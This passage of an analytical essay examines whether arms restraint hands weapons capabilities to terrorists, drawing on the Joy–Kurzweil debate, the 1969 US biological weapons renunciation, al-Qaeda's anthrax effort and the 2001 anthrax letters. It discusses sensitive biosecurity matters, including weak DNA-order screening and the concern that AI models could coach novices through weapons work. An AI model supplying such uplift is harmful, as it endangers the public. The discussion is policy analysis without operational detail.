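# Whether Restraint by Responsible States Leaves Destructive Capabilities to Non-State Actors

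## The claim that restraint disarms only those who keep to it

Restraint, in arms control and research policy, is a decision not to develop, make, keep, sell, publish or use a capability. A government, a company or a scientific community can make this decision alone or by agreement with others. The United States, for example, gave up biological weapons on its own, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 later made similar decisions binding on most states. Relinquishment is restraint applied to research, so that nobody produces the knowledge or the technology.

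A common objection to treaties and codes of conduct is that they bind only the people who accept them, and people who plan mass murder accept neither. Critics conclude that when responsible states and laboratories hold back, the advantage goes to non-state actors such as lone attackers, terrorist groups, insurgents and criminal organisations. Other writers argue that most destructive capabilities come from states, and that a state that never builds a weapon cannot lose it, sell it or show others that it works. The two sides have disagreed over pathogens, mines and nanotechnology, over autonomous weapons in 2015, and recently over artificial intelligence.

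### The exchange between Joy, Kurzweil and More

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, framed the debate in an April 2000 article in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn’t need us*. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three fast-advancing fields: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom). Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and, at least for a time, closely guarded information, while biological and chemical programmes tended to require large-scale work. Joy expected the new fields to require neither rare materials nor large-scale work, so that individuals and small groups could cause destruction with knowledge alone. Because engineered organisms and microscopic robots might copy themselves, a single release could also keep growing without further effort by the attacker.

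Joy considered defences and rejected them. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system made of machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought that such a shield might malfunction and attack the biosphere, and that shields against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects just as bad. This left one realistic course, to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. It would take a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, on a far larger scale and inside commercial laboratories, at some cost to privacy and trade secrets. (The comparison was an unlucky one, as the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.)

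Joy's chief fear was the empowerment of "extreme individuals". The charge against relinquishment was that it would give these individuals the advantage, and so bring about what Joy meant it to prevent.

The philosopher Max More made that charge within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted human enhancement through technology. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and argued that partial relinquishment would raise the odds of disaster "by disarming the responsible" while people full of hatred and ambition kept their powers. As evidence, More cited the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments had failed to stop even though the technology is terrifying and fairly easy to detect. The example is weaker than it looks, because by 2000 only a handful of additional states had the bomb, including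 India and Pakistan, and no terrorist group did.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but disputed Joy's remedy. Kurzweil argued that a government could not close down nanotechnology like a single project, because miniaturisation leads to it in every branch of technology and many teams pursue it for different ends. If responsible institutions abandoned the field, he argued, the work would continue underground, without ethics or regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible practitioners with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Rules also burden the two sides unequally. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil remarked that a bioterrorist need not put an invention through the FDA, the US drug regulator, while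 the maker of an antiviral drug must.

Drexler (1986) made an earlier version of the argument in *Engines of Creation*, which held that one-sided suppression of nanotechnology and AI would amount to unilateral disarmament. Drexler mainly expected a repressive state to benefit, and discussed the "hacker in a basement" as a problem for inspectors. The book considers several ways of stopping research (personal abstention, local bans, a worldwide agreement and conquest). Drexler expected all of them to fail, but did see a use for selective delay while defences caught up.

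The worry about rival states features in the argument over slowing AI. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but warned that not building AI at all might simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted a pause and an attempt at a deal with China. This worry is separate from the one about terrorists, and evidence about rival states is a poor guide to what terrorists will manage. A rival state can build almost anything the abstaining state can, but it can also sign a treaty, admit inspectors and fear retaliation. A terrorist group does none of this reliably, and it has far fewer people, laboratories and funds.

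### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment but disagreed with Joy about its "granularity", meaning how much technology people should give up. Fine-grained relinquishment means forgoing particular designs or practices while the rest of the field continues under regulation.

Kurzweil's examples came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had drafted guidelines against building artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The engineer Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines must fetch the instructions for their own reproduction from a secure central server, so they stop copying themselves if the server stops sending. Kurzweil conceded that this design can't be used with biological organisms.

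A narrow limit places little burden on compliant researchers and lets most defensive work continue, but it does no more than a broad one to stop a determined violator. More had already argued that less cautious developers would refuse even the fine-grained version, so open societies had to move faster and build protections. The Foresight Institute guidelines warn that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evade it. The arithmetic is correct, but one laboratory in ten thousand can finish the work only if it can do without the suppliers, trained staff and published results of the other 9,999.

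Kurzweil cited the computer virus, a self-replicating threat that had not existed a few decades before, as evidence that defence can keep up. The article gives an estimate, with no calculation, that protective software had held the damage to less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit that people get from computers and networks. In a later *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil attributed this success to responsible practitioners having wide access to the relevant knowledge. It is doubtful how far this carries over to disease, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Kurzweil answered that people respond far more vigorously to lethal threats than to nuisances. Amodei, who has revived Joy's warning in connection with AI, is less hopeful, and in *The Adolescence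 of Technology* (2026) sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology and expects only limited help from defensive measures.

The parties were closer than their language suggests. Joy took part in the discussion of the Foresight guidelines and proposed that developers should have to carry insurance. Five years later he and Kurzweil wrote *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) after the US government published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, in an open database. They called this extremely foolish. They favoured publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that may partly explain the virus's virulence, but sharing the complete sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances. They also wanted a crash research programme on antiviral defences. The sequence was already public by then, and they admitted that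 it would be hard to withdraw.

### The premises of the objection and of its rival

The objection needs four premises:

1. Non-state actors will not comply with the restraint.
2. They can get the capability without help from the states that abstain.
3. The abstaining states lose a defence that they would otherwise have had.
4. That loss outweighs whatever the restraint gains.

A group bent on mass murder will ignore a ban, but the chemical suppliers, shippers and laboratory technicians it depends on may still comply.

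Whether such a group can manage on its own is a harder matter. Joy pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them freely. Uranium and plutonium are examples of a choke point: a material, machine or service that every route to a weapon needs and that few suppliers control. Ideas have no choke point once they are public. But written ideas are seldom enough. Much of laboratory work consists of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not convey. Drexler made the same distinction in passing: "know-what isn't the same as know-how". Amodei applies it to biology, where genomes are freely available while certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. (The fear in that essay is that AI models will supply the missing help interactively, much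 as technical support talks a customer through a repair.)

Companies that make DNA to order are an effective choke point only if they refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, the genome that Joy and Kurzweil had wanted to keep out of public view.

Whether restraint removes a state's defences depends on what the state would have used for protection. A government facing a germ attack needs detectors, drugs, vaccines and people who understand the agent, not germ weapons of its own. A ban on weapons can leave all of these defences in place, but a ban on the underlying research cannot, so Kurzweil's criticism applies much more strongly to Joy's broad proposal than to ordinary arms control. Some capabilities do serve for both attack and defence; for example, a drone that can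 attack a convoy may also be able to watch over one.

The objection depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which compares the harm attackers can do with a given effort to the harm defenders can prevent with the same effort. Drexler thought defenders would usually have the advantage, since they fight on prepared ground with more resources and more allies. Joy thought no shield would work in time. This pessimism helps Joy's case in a way he does not spell out in the article, because a state that abstains gives up little protection if defence is hopeless. The objection is strongest where defence works well and requires the knowledge that the state has renounced.

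The rival argument also appears in Joy's article, to explain why the United States abandoned biological weapons. Joy wrote that creating them would take an enormous effort, but others could then easily duplicate them, and they might fall into the hands of rogue nations or terrorist groups. A country that pursued such weapons would therefore be creating a threat to itself. This reasoning holds only if the weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, states are the ones that fund the invention, and some of what they make gets out. It also requires that no other supplier is ready to step in when one state stops.

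These conditions fit a secret military programme rather well but Joy's own three fields badly. By Joy's account, corporations were doing almost all the work in those fields, for profit, and a government's renunciation deprives nobody of the technology if private firms carry on developing it.

The two arguments therefore conflict over whether a non-state actor can do the first, expensive piece of work or can only copy what others have done. The answer may well differ between weapons.

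### Kinds of restraint, kinds of actor and routes to a capability

"Restraint" covers several policies with different effects. In a unilateral renunciation, one state gives up a weapon regardless of what others do. A treaty commits many states to common rules, sometimes with inspections. In a research moratorium, scientists stop a line of work, ideally before anyone has the result. Under supply controls, states or companies withhold materials, machines or services from certain buyers, though they may still use these themselves. In a withheld release, a developer finishes something but keeps it from the public, as Joy and Kurzweil wished the government had done with the influenza genome.

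Under supply control or withheld release, the holder keeps the capability and can still use it for protection. The only people who might lose a defence are outsiders who would have used the capability to protect themselves.

Non-state actors differ at least as much. A lone attacker may have skill or patience but rarely has both along with the wish to kill. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, since a person able to release a plague is probably highly trained and disciplined, with a career to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the post and evaded capture for nearly twenty years. A terrorist group can pool money and labour. Insurgents may hold territory, with workshops and captured depots, and they need weapons in quantity. Criminal organisations want a return on their money and will usually prefer buying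 weapons to inventing them. A proxy, meaning an armed group that a state arms, trains or pays, can receive weapons that it could never have made.

Restraint by a state affects some routes to a capability much more than others.

| Route | What the group needs | What restraint can change |
|---|---|---|
| Own development | Skilled people, materials, time to fail | Little, unless the group is copying a state's design or needs something from a choke point |
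| Market purchase | Money and a willing seller | Removes one seller; others may remain |
| Diversion: theft, looting, leak or sale from a state's stocks | Access to a depot, a network or an insider | Removes the stock, if the state destroys it |
| Gift from a sponsor | A state with a reason to arm the group | Nothing, unless the sponsor itself abstains |
| Published knowledge | The skill to use it | A great deal before publication, almost nothing afterwards |

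Non-state actors who develop their own weapons can improvise them outside industry from ordinary materials, and a distant government's renunciation will not prevent that. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin, a nerve gas, that it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, was a researcher in the American biodefence programme. His case is awkward for both arguments. It supports the view that state laboratories are a source of danger, but his laboratory was doing defensive work, which a state would normally continue after renouncing the weapon.

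### A test for whether restraint makes the threat worse

When a state gives up a weapon, it no longer leaks, sells or demonstrates it, and people avoid the harm that would have followed. But the state may also fail to prevent harm that it would have prevented with the weapon or the knowledge that came with it. Restraint worsens the threat from non-state actors only if the harm the state no longer prevents is greater than the harm people avoid.

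Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state runs a weapons programme and that over ten years there is a 10 per cent chance that a terrorist group obtains the weapon from it, and a further 2 per cent chance that a group develops the weapon alone. An attack would kill 2,000 people, but countermeasures from the programme would save half of them. With the programme running, the expected toll is 12 per cent of 1,000, or 120 deaths.

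If the state closes the programme, it also loses the countermeasures. Removing the risk of a leak avoids 10 per cent of 1,000 deaths, so *L* is 100. The group working alone remains, and its attack would now kill 2,000 people instead of 1,000, so *D* is 2 per cent of the extra 1,000, or 20. The expected toll falls from 120 to 40. Restraint has made people safer, even though the state gave up a real defence and the terrorists did not agree to any restraint themselves.

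Other suppliers can reverse the result. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a group that would have got the weapon from this state gets it from another country instead. Closing the programme then removes only one percentage point of risk, and *L* shrinks to 10. The population still faces an 11 per cent chance of attack, now without countermeasures, so *D* grows to 110 and the expected toll rises to 220. If the other suppliers remain but the state keeps its defensive research when it gives up the weapon, *D* falls to zero and the toll is 110, slightly lower than at the start.

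| Invented case | *L* | *D* | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme continues | – | – | 120 |
| Programme closed, no other supplier | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Programme closed, other suppliers fill nine-tenths of the gap | 10 | 110 | 220 |
| Same suppliers, but the state keeps its defensive research | 10 | 0 | 110 |

In general form, let *p* be the chance that a group gets the weapon from the state in question, *q* the chance that it succeeds by some other route, *s* the share of *p* that other suppliers would replace, *f* the share of the harm that the lost defence would have prevented, and *H* the harm of an attack without that defence. For small chances,

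*L* = *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)*H* and *D* = (*q* + *ps*)*fH*.

*H* appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. A larger catastrophe makes the choice more important but doesn't change which policy is better, so a vivid account of what terrorists might do with a weapon doesn't support either keeping it or giving it up. This holds only if an attack does the same harm whatever the weapon's source. A weapon from a military arsenal will often be deadlier than a home-made one, which would make *L* larger than the formula gives.

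The test omits wars between states and the medical and economic benefits that More and Kurzweil thought broad relinquishment would destroy, and these may decide whether a policy is wise overall. No one can observe *L* directly, because it consists of thefts and sales that never took place. Historical evidence can be used to estimate it roughly, and the estimate for any particular weapon depends on three questions.

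- **By what route did non-state actors get the capability, or fail to get it?** Diversion from the abstaining state's own stocks or laboratories counts towards *L*; success by a group's own efforts counts towards *D*.
- **What means of defence did the abstaining states lose?** They may have lost the weapon alone, or also the research, the tools and the trained people that protection requires.
- **Who else supplied it?** Other governments, private firms and open publications can each undo the effect of one state's decision, and a choke point makes it harder for them to do so.

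## Biological weapons after the United States gave them up in 1969

The United States began work on biological weapons during the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Army scientists had weapons that spread tularaemia, which can kill, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mostly disables, as well as fungi for attacking crops. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. If one-sided restraint gives terrorists an advantage, the effect should have appeared in the half-century since.

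### What Nixon renounced, and the argument for it

Nixon admitted in his public *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had reviewed US chemical and biological programmes for more than fifteen years. The same day, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set out the new policy in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. The United States renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and the Secretary of Defense had to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The order still allowed research for defensive purposes such as immunisation, including research into the offensive aspects of these agents needed to determine what defences the country required.

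Nixon was less strict about chemical weapons. The United States kept its stocks to deter other countries and retaliate, and promised only not to use them first. Toxins, the poisons that living things make, could have been classed as either chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins a few months after he renounced biological weapons.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had become a government consultant on arms control in 1963, was the scientist who pressed hardest for the decision. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls a tour of Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. A colonel told him the army was making anthrax there because it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than the atomic bomb. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because a country that could afford nuclear weapons had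 a strong interest in keeping mass destruction expensive.

Fear of terrorists, or at least of murderous individuals, was part of the argument early on. Kramer (1966), in *Scientists Consider, And Act On, Dangers of Biological Warfare*, reported for Harvard's student newspaper on a letter to President Johnson that more than 5,000 scientists had signed. Meselson, one of its two organisers, said that chemical and biological weapons were not yet cheap but would be "once the pioneering stage is completed", and that a single insane person could then wipe out New York. Kramer himself added that even if the government kept its methods secret, people who know that a method exists are more likely to look for it.

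Meselson made a broader version of the case to the Senate in April 1969, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He argued that germs take days to act and cannot damage missiles, so a nuclear power that attacked another with them would leave its victim able to retaliate in full. Germ weapons were more useful to small and poor countries without nuclear weapons. Meselson also thought that guerrillas would gain more than governments if poison gas became an ordinary weapon, because guerrillas usually know where government troops are and the troops seldom know where to find them.

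By the time Nixon decided to give up biological weapons, the argument for doing so covered both states and terrorists. Meselson told PBS's *Plague War* that the papers submitted to the president described an American programme pioneering weapons with which many other states, "and even non-state entities", could destroy the United States. "Why pioneer it for other people?" he asked. Meselson never met Nixon and does not claim to know his reasons. He had heard from Kissinger that, on toxins, the only passage that mattered to Nixon was one about the president's own credibility. In *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme for Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker also points to the criticism the government faced in 1969 for spraying herbicides in Vietnam.

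Meselson's accounts of how well the weapons worked are hard to reconcile. In 1969 he told the Senate that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. Three decades later he told PBS that army trials with animals in the Pacific had been very successful. The accounts differ partly because infecting monkeys does not show what would happen to people. But Meselson also told PBS that the supposed ineffectiveness of biological weapons was a myth, and "a good myth", since people who believe it have less reason to build them. Tucker's review suggests that Nixon's renunciation was itself meant to mislead poorer countries into thinking that germs had too little military value to be worth the effort. On this reading, restraint worked partly by making the weapons seem of little use, and a continuing American programme would have suggested that they were valuable.

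The advisers' case rested on biological weapons being hard to invent and on a forecast that they would be easy to copy. There was good evidence that they were hard to invent. The American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and occupied thousands of technical staff, and Meselson knew of no country that had succeeded without a massive effort.

### The Convention and the Soviet programme

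The American decision helped advance a treaty against biological weapons that Britain had already proposed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They may not pass such material to anyone else, and each must forbid the same activities on its own territory.

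The exemption for protective work is unavoidable, since a laboratory cannot develop or test a vaccine without the germ that causes the disease. It also makes the treaty hard to police, because the same room, staff and cultures can be used for defensive or offensive work. In the late 1990s the CIA had a copy of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet made and tested without live germs, and classed the work as defensive. When the *New York Times* revealed this in 2001, arms control experts disagreed over whether the treaty allowed it.

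The Convention has no inspectors. Governments negotiated over a verification system for years, until the United States withdrew from the talks in 2001. Meselson, who had attended one round as part of the American delegation, told Statecraft that the drug manufacturers' association had assumed that visits to factories would hurt its members. After the talks had collapsed, he asked Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, who replied that the industry would welcome verification because its valuable secrets were in research laboratories, not on the production line.

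Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when the Convention's members set up a working group with compliance and verification among its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group had until December 2026 to finish, but in August it still had a great deal to do, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The August session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still being revised, as CBW Events described in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned its members that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

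The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only when senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

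In their official declaration that year, the Russians described the large plants as standby facilities, ready to produce weapons on an order from Moscow. Meselson pointed out to PBS that the Convention bans making and storing the weapons but not building a factory for them. He could only guess at the motive. Soviet leaders may have thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick to keep them in second place, or they may have believed it and wanted a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. Meselson was also drawn to a third possibility, that a small part of the government had continued the programme without high-level review, much as the Americans had done for fifteen years.

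Critics of arms control were right that somebody would cheat, but it was the Soviet Union, a superpower, that did. Its cheating is a serious objection to an unverified treaty, but weak evidence that restraint helps terrorists. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, since the United States relied on its nuclear forces to deter an attack.

The Soviet programme created another possible source of expertise for terrorists. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay, and Western governments worried that some would sell their skills abroad. Meselson told PBS that he knew of no case, but he was speaking only about people he knew. He also doubted that any one émigré could have handled every step from choosing a strain to producing a finished munition, because the work involved many separate specialities.

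Meselson thinks a treaty is worth having even without inspectors, because when a committee discusses whether to start a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other governments find out. He takes this argument from a former Soviet negotiator. The Soviet committees evidently went ahead anyway, and a terrorist group has no foreign ministry to raise the question. The treaty's effect on terrorists must therefore come from what its members refrain from making and from the people they prosecute.

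### Al-Qaeda's attempt

Al-Qaeda began working on biological weapons in 1999, thirty years after Nixon's decision. Outsiders know about the start of this work largely from two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American invasion. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reconstruct the history in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

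On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent Atif a message about a book he had been reading. Zawahiri considered germ weapons as destructive as nuclear ones and very difficult to defend against. Despite their danger, he wrote, al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention", by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Defense Secretary, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

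George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that the group's leaders may have turned to germs out of frustration with a stagnant nuclear programme. But the memo is the group's own account, and its author was writing privately and had no reason to shape it for Western readers.

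It is also awkward evidence for both sides of the argument about restraint. The renunciation of 1969 does not appear in it as an opportunity. Al-Qaeda's leaders learned of the weapons from people who were trying to rouse their own country to defend itself. Yet Zawahiri's reading list included a book from 1949 by a scientist who had worked in the American wartime programme, so the old programme did leave something behind for imitators, if only in the library. Meselson told Statecraft that speculation in the press may do more harm than good and that he himself had always kept quiet. (The remark about New York that he gave to a student newspaper in 1966 suggests that this is not quite how it was.)

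The effort was codenamed "Yogurt" and had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, and his first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a government research institute in Pakistan. Rauf travelled to Europe, gathered what he could from scientific contacts, and wrote back to complain about money. He failed to obtain either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or a vaccine for the people who would handle it. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dropped him in 2000.

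The next head of the project was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. He joined through Jemaah Islamiya, a Southeast Asian group allied with al-Qaeda, and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Sufaat fled to Pakistan and then to Indonesia, where he asked a Jemaah Islamiya leader's relative, who worked in microbiology at an Indonesian institute, to help restart the project, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

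A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been further advanced than American intelligence agencies had believed before the war, but Pita and Gunaratna do not describe it producing a usable weapon. The first phase failed because the specialist could not get the material and his employers would not pay properly. An invasion broke up the second phase, so nobody can tell how Sufaat would have done with more time, though his qualifications were modest for the task.

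Al-Qaeda's experience suggests that supply controls can also hinder groups that ignore the law. It had no scruples about violating a ban, but it depended on scientists with access to microbe collections and repeatedly failed to recruit them. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, there was also no evidence that any state had supplied a terrorist group with a biological weapon. A government that did so would risk massive retaliation if anyone traced the attack to it.

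### The letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, while American forces were preparing to attack al-Qaeda, someone inside the United States posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made another seventeen ill.

The FBI eventually concluded that the material came from a flask at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, where the weapons programme had been based. Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the institute, was responsible for the flask, and investigators decided that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

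Much of the scientific evidence was genetic. Investigators found a combination of rare variants in the attack material and looked for it in samples from laboratories that held the strain. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a review commissioned by the FBI. Its committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it, partly because similar variants might have arisen separately in other cultures. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill preparing the material had taken. It did not examine the rest of the FBI's case, which rested on Ivins's working hours, emails and behaviour, so the review weakens the FBI's conclusion but does not implicate anyone else.

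If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history used material diverted from a state laboratory. Scientists had isolated the strain from a Texan cow in 1981, so it did not come from the weapons programme that Nixon had closed. The laboratory held it under the exemption for protective work. An insider who already had the training, equipment and germs could skip the stages at which al-Qaeda had failed.

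The 2001 attack also led to a large expansion of American biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous agents. Better vaccines and detectors may well justify the risk, but since the attack it has been hard to defend the common view of biodefence as purely protective.

### Why written instructions did not suffice

The terrorists who failed may only have been poor or unlucky. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, looked for a more general cause in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet programmes and compared those programmes with smaller ones, including Iraq's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, which had failed with biological weapons before it turned to sarin.

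She found that access to materials and written procedures explained little of the difference between success and failure. Biological work depends on tacit knowledge, partly because living organisms behave differently from batch to batch and from place to place. Even within the Soviet programme, a new plant that had the documents from an old one still needed people who had done the work, and then a long period of adjustment.

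Organisation mattered just as much. A weapon requires several kinds of specialist, and each must understand enough of the others' problems to solve their own. Teams learn this by staying together and talking freely, but managers tend to separate people and limit what they know in order to keep the work secret. Political interference and rivalry also hinder the work. These problems are worse for a clandestine group than for a state, because the group must hide from the police, move when they come close and choose its members for loyalty. Zawahiri, who searched for one capable specialist, seems to have misunderstood the problem.

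Her evidence is limited because the programmes she knew best wanted weapons that would work reliably in war, and a terrorist may be satisfied with much less. A few letters that killed five people closed offices and frightened a country. For attacks on the scale that Meselson feared, however, the comparison with states is fair, and it suggests that terrorists would have difficulty carrying them out. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), a report from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, took a similar middle position, arguing that some writers had overstated how easily terrorists could use germs to kill on a large scale, but that germs might still be substantially easier to acquire than nuclear weapons.

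The usual reply is that history is a poor guide because biotechnology researchers can now buy much of what once required skill. They can order DNA by post, buy kits for tasks that used to take months to learn, and pay a contract laboratory to do the rest. In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature, using DNA ordered from a company. The work cost around $100,000. Trials of whether AI models help laboratory novices are also relevant.

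Defenders of the tacit knowledge argument can answer that Evans had spent his career on viruses of this family, and that the team bought only part of the work and already had the experience to use it. Buying services is also risky for an attacker, since each supplier may ask what the order is for. Still, the tacit knowledge argument is getting weaker, because some of the skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley showed past programmes lacked are now for sale. A cohesive team that can work in secret is harder to buy, and there is less sign of that becoming easier.

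### Whether the renunciation helped terrorists

The American decision does well on the test of routes, defences and suppliers, though for somewhat different reasons than its advocates gave.

No known terrorist group got a biological weapon because the United States had stopped making them. Al-Qaeda tried to develop its own and would have met the same difficulties whatever Nixon had decided. The one deadly attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, probably used material from an American laboratory, and the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher. If the weapons programme had continued, there would have been larger stocks and more people with the kind of access he had.

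The United States lost little on the defensive side. Nixon kept research on vaccines and protection, including the study of offensive methods it required. The army spent less on biological defence during the 1970s, but the renunciation did not require this. A stock of tularaemia bombs would not have helped against al-Qaeda, which had no cities to threaten and did not fear death. The harm that restraint adds, *D* in the earlier test, is therefore close to zero, no matter how many terrorists ignore the ban.

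The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while the United States withdrew, and Iraq started one in the 1980s, so weapons could still have leaked from other states despite American restraint. No biological weapon from either country is known to have reached terrorists. A few decades without a known transfer is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the risk when even one transfer would matter.

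Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings also imply that restraint brought less benefit than Meselson claimed. If a weapon is hard to copy as well as hard to invent, American pioneering work would have helped a terrorist group less than he feared, at least unless the group got hold of the people or the finished product. But the objection to restraint assumes that such a group can succeed alone, and the same findings make that less likely. The United States lost almost no defence by giving up the weapons, so even a modest reduction in the risk of theft or imitation was worth having.

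As civilian biology advances, renouncing biological weapons could do less to keep the capability from terrorists. Nixon could close a military programme because the government owned it, but he could not have closed a worldwide industry that sells DNA, equipment and expertise for medicine. A future attacker might learn more from that industry than from any arsenal. Protection would then depend more on the defensive research that the Convention allows and on suppliers' willingness to turn customers away.

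## Chemical weapons: Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State

Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State are the only non-state groups known to researchers to have made chemical warfare agents in useful quantities, so they are the best evidence of what such a group can do without a state's help. Both had more resources than al-Qaeda's germ project, which was given a few thousand dollars and one specialist at a time. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had millions of dollars, its own production buildings and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Two decades later, Islamic State had a captured university and the industry around Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

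Only Islamic State's programme is a test of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Convention came into force in April 1997, two years after Aum's attack in Tokyo, and at the time of the attack Japan had no law against making sarin. Aum's record is therefore evidence of what a rich group can manage alone. Islamic State worked in Iraq and Syria, which had both joined the Convention by the time the group captured Mosul in 2014.

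### Aum Shinrikyo's money, staff and results

The fullest study of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and six co-authors (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). They drew on interviews with former members, some of them under sentence of death. In the Japanese edition, *オウム真理教*, they particularly thank one of these members, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, whom Japan hanged in 2018. Philipp Bleek, a non-proliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He writes that apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about biological weapons before, because only the gas had caused casualties. The members were recalling events some fifteen years old and had reasons to play down their own part. Physical evidence supports their accounts in places. For instance, samples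 that the police had kept closely matched an anthrax strain held at the university where the head of the biological programme had studied.

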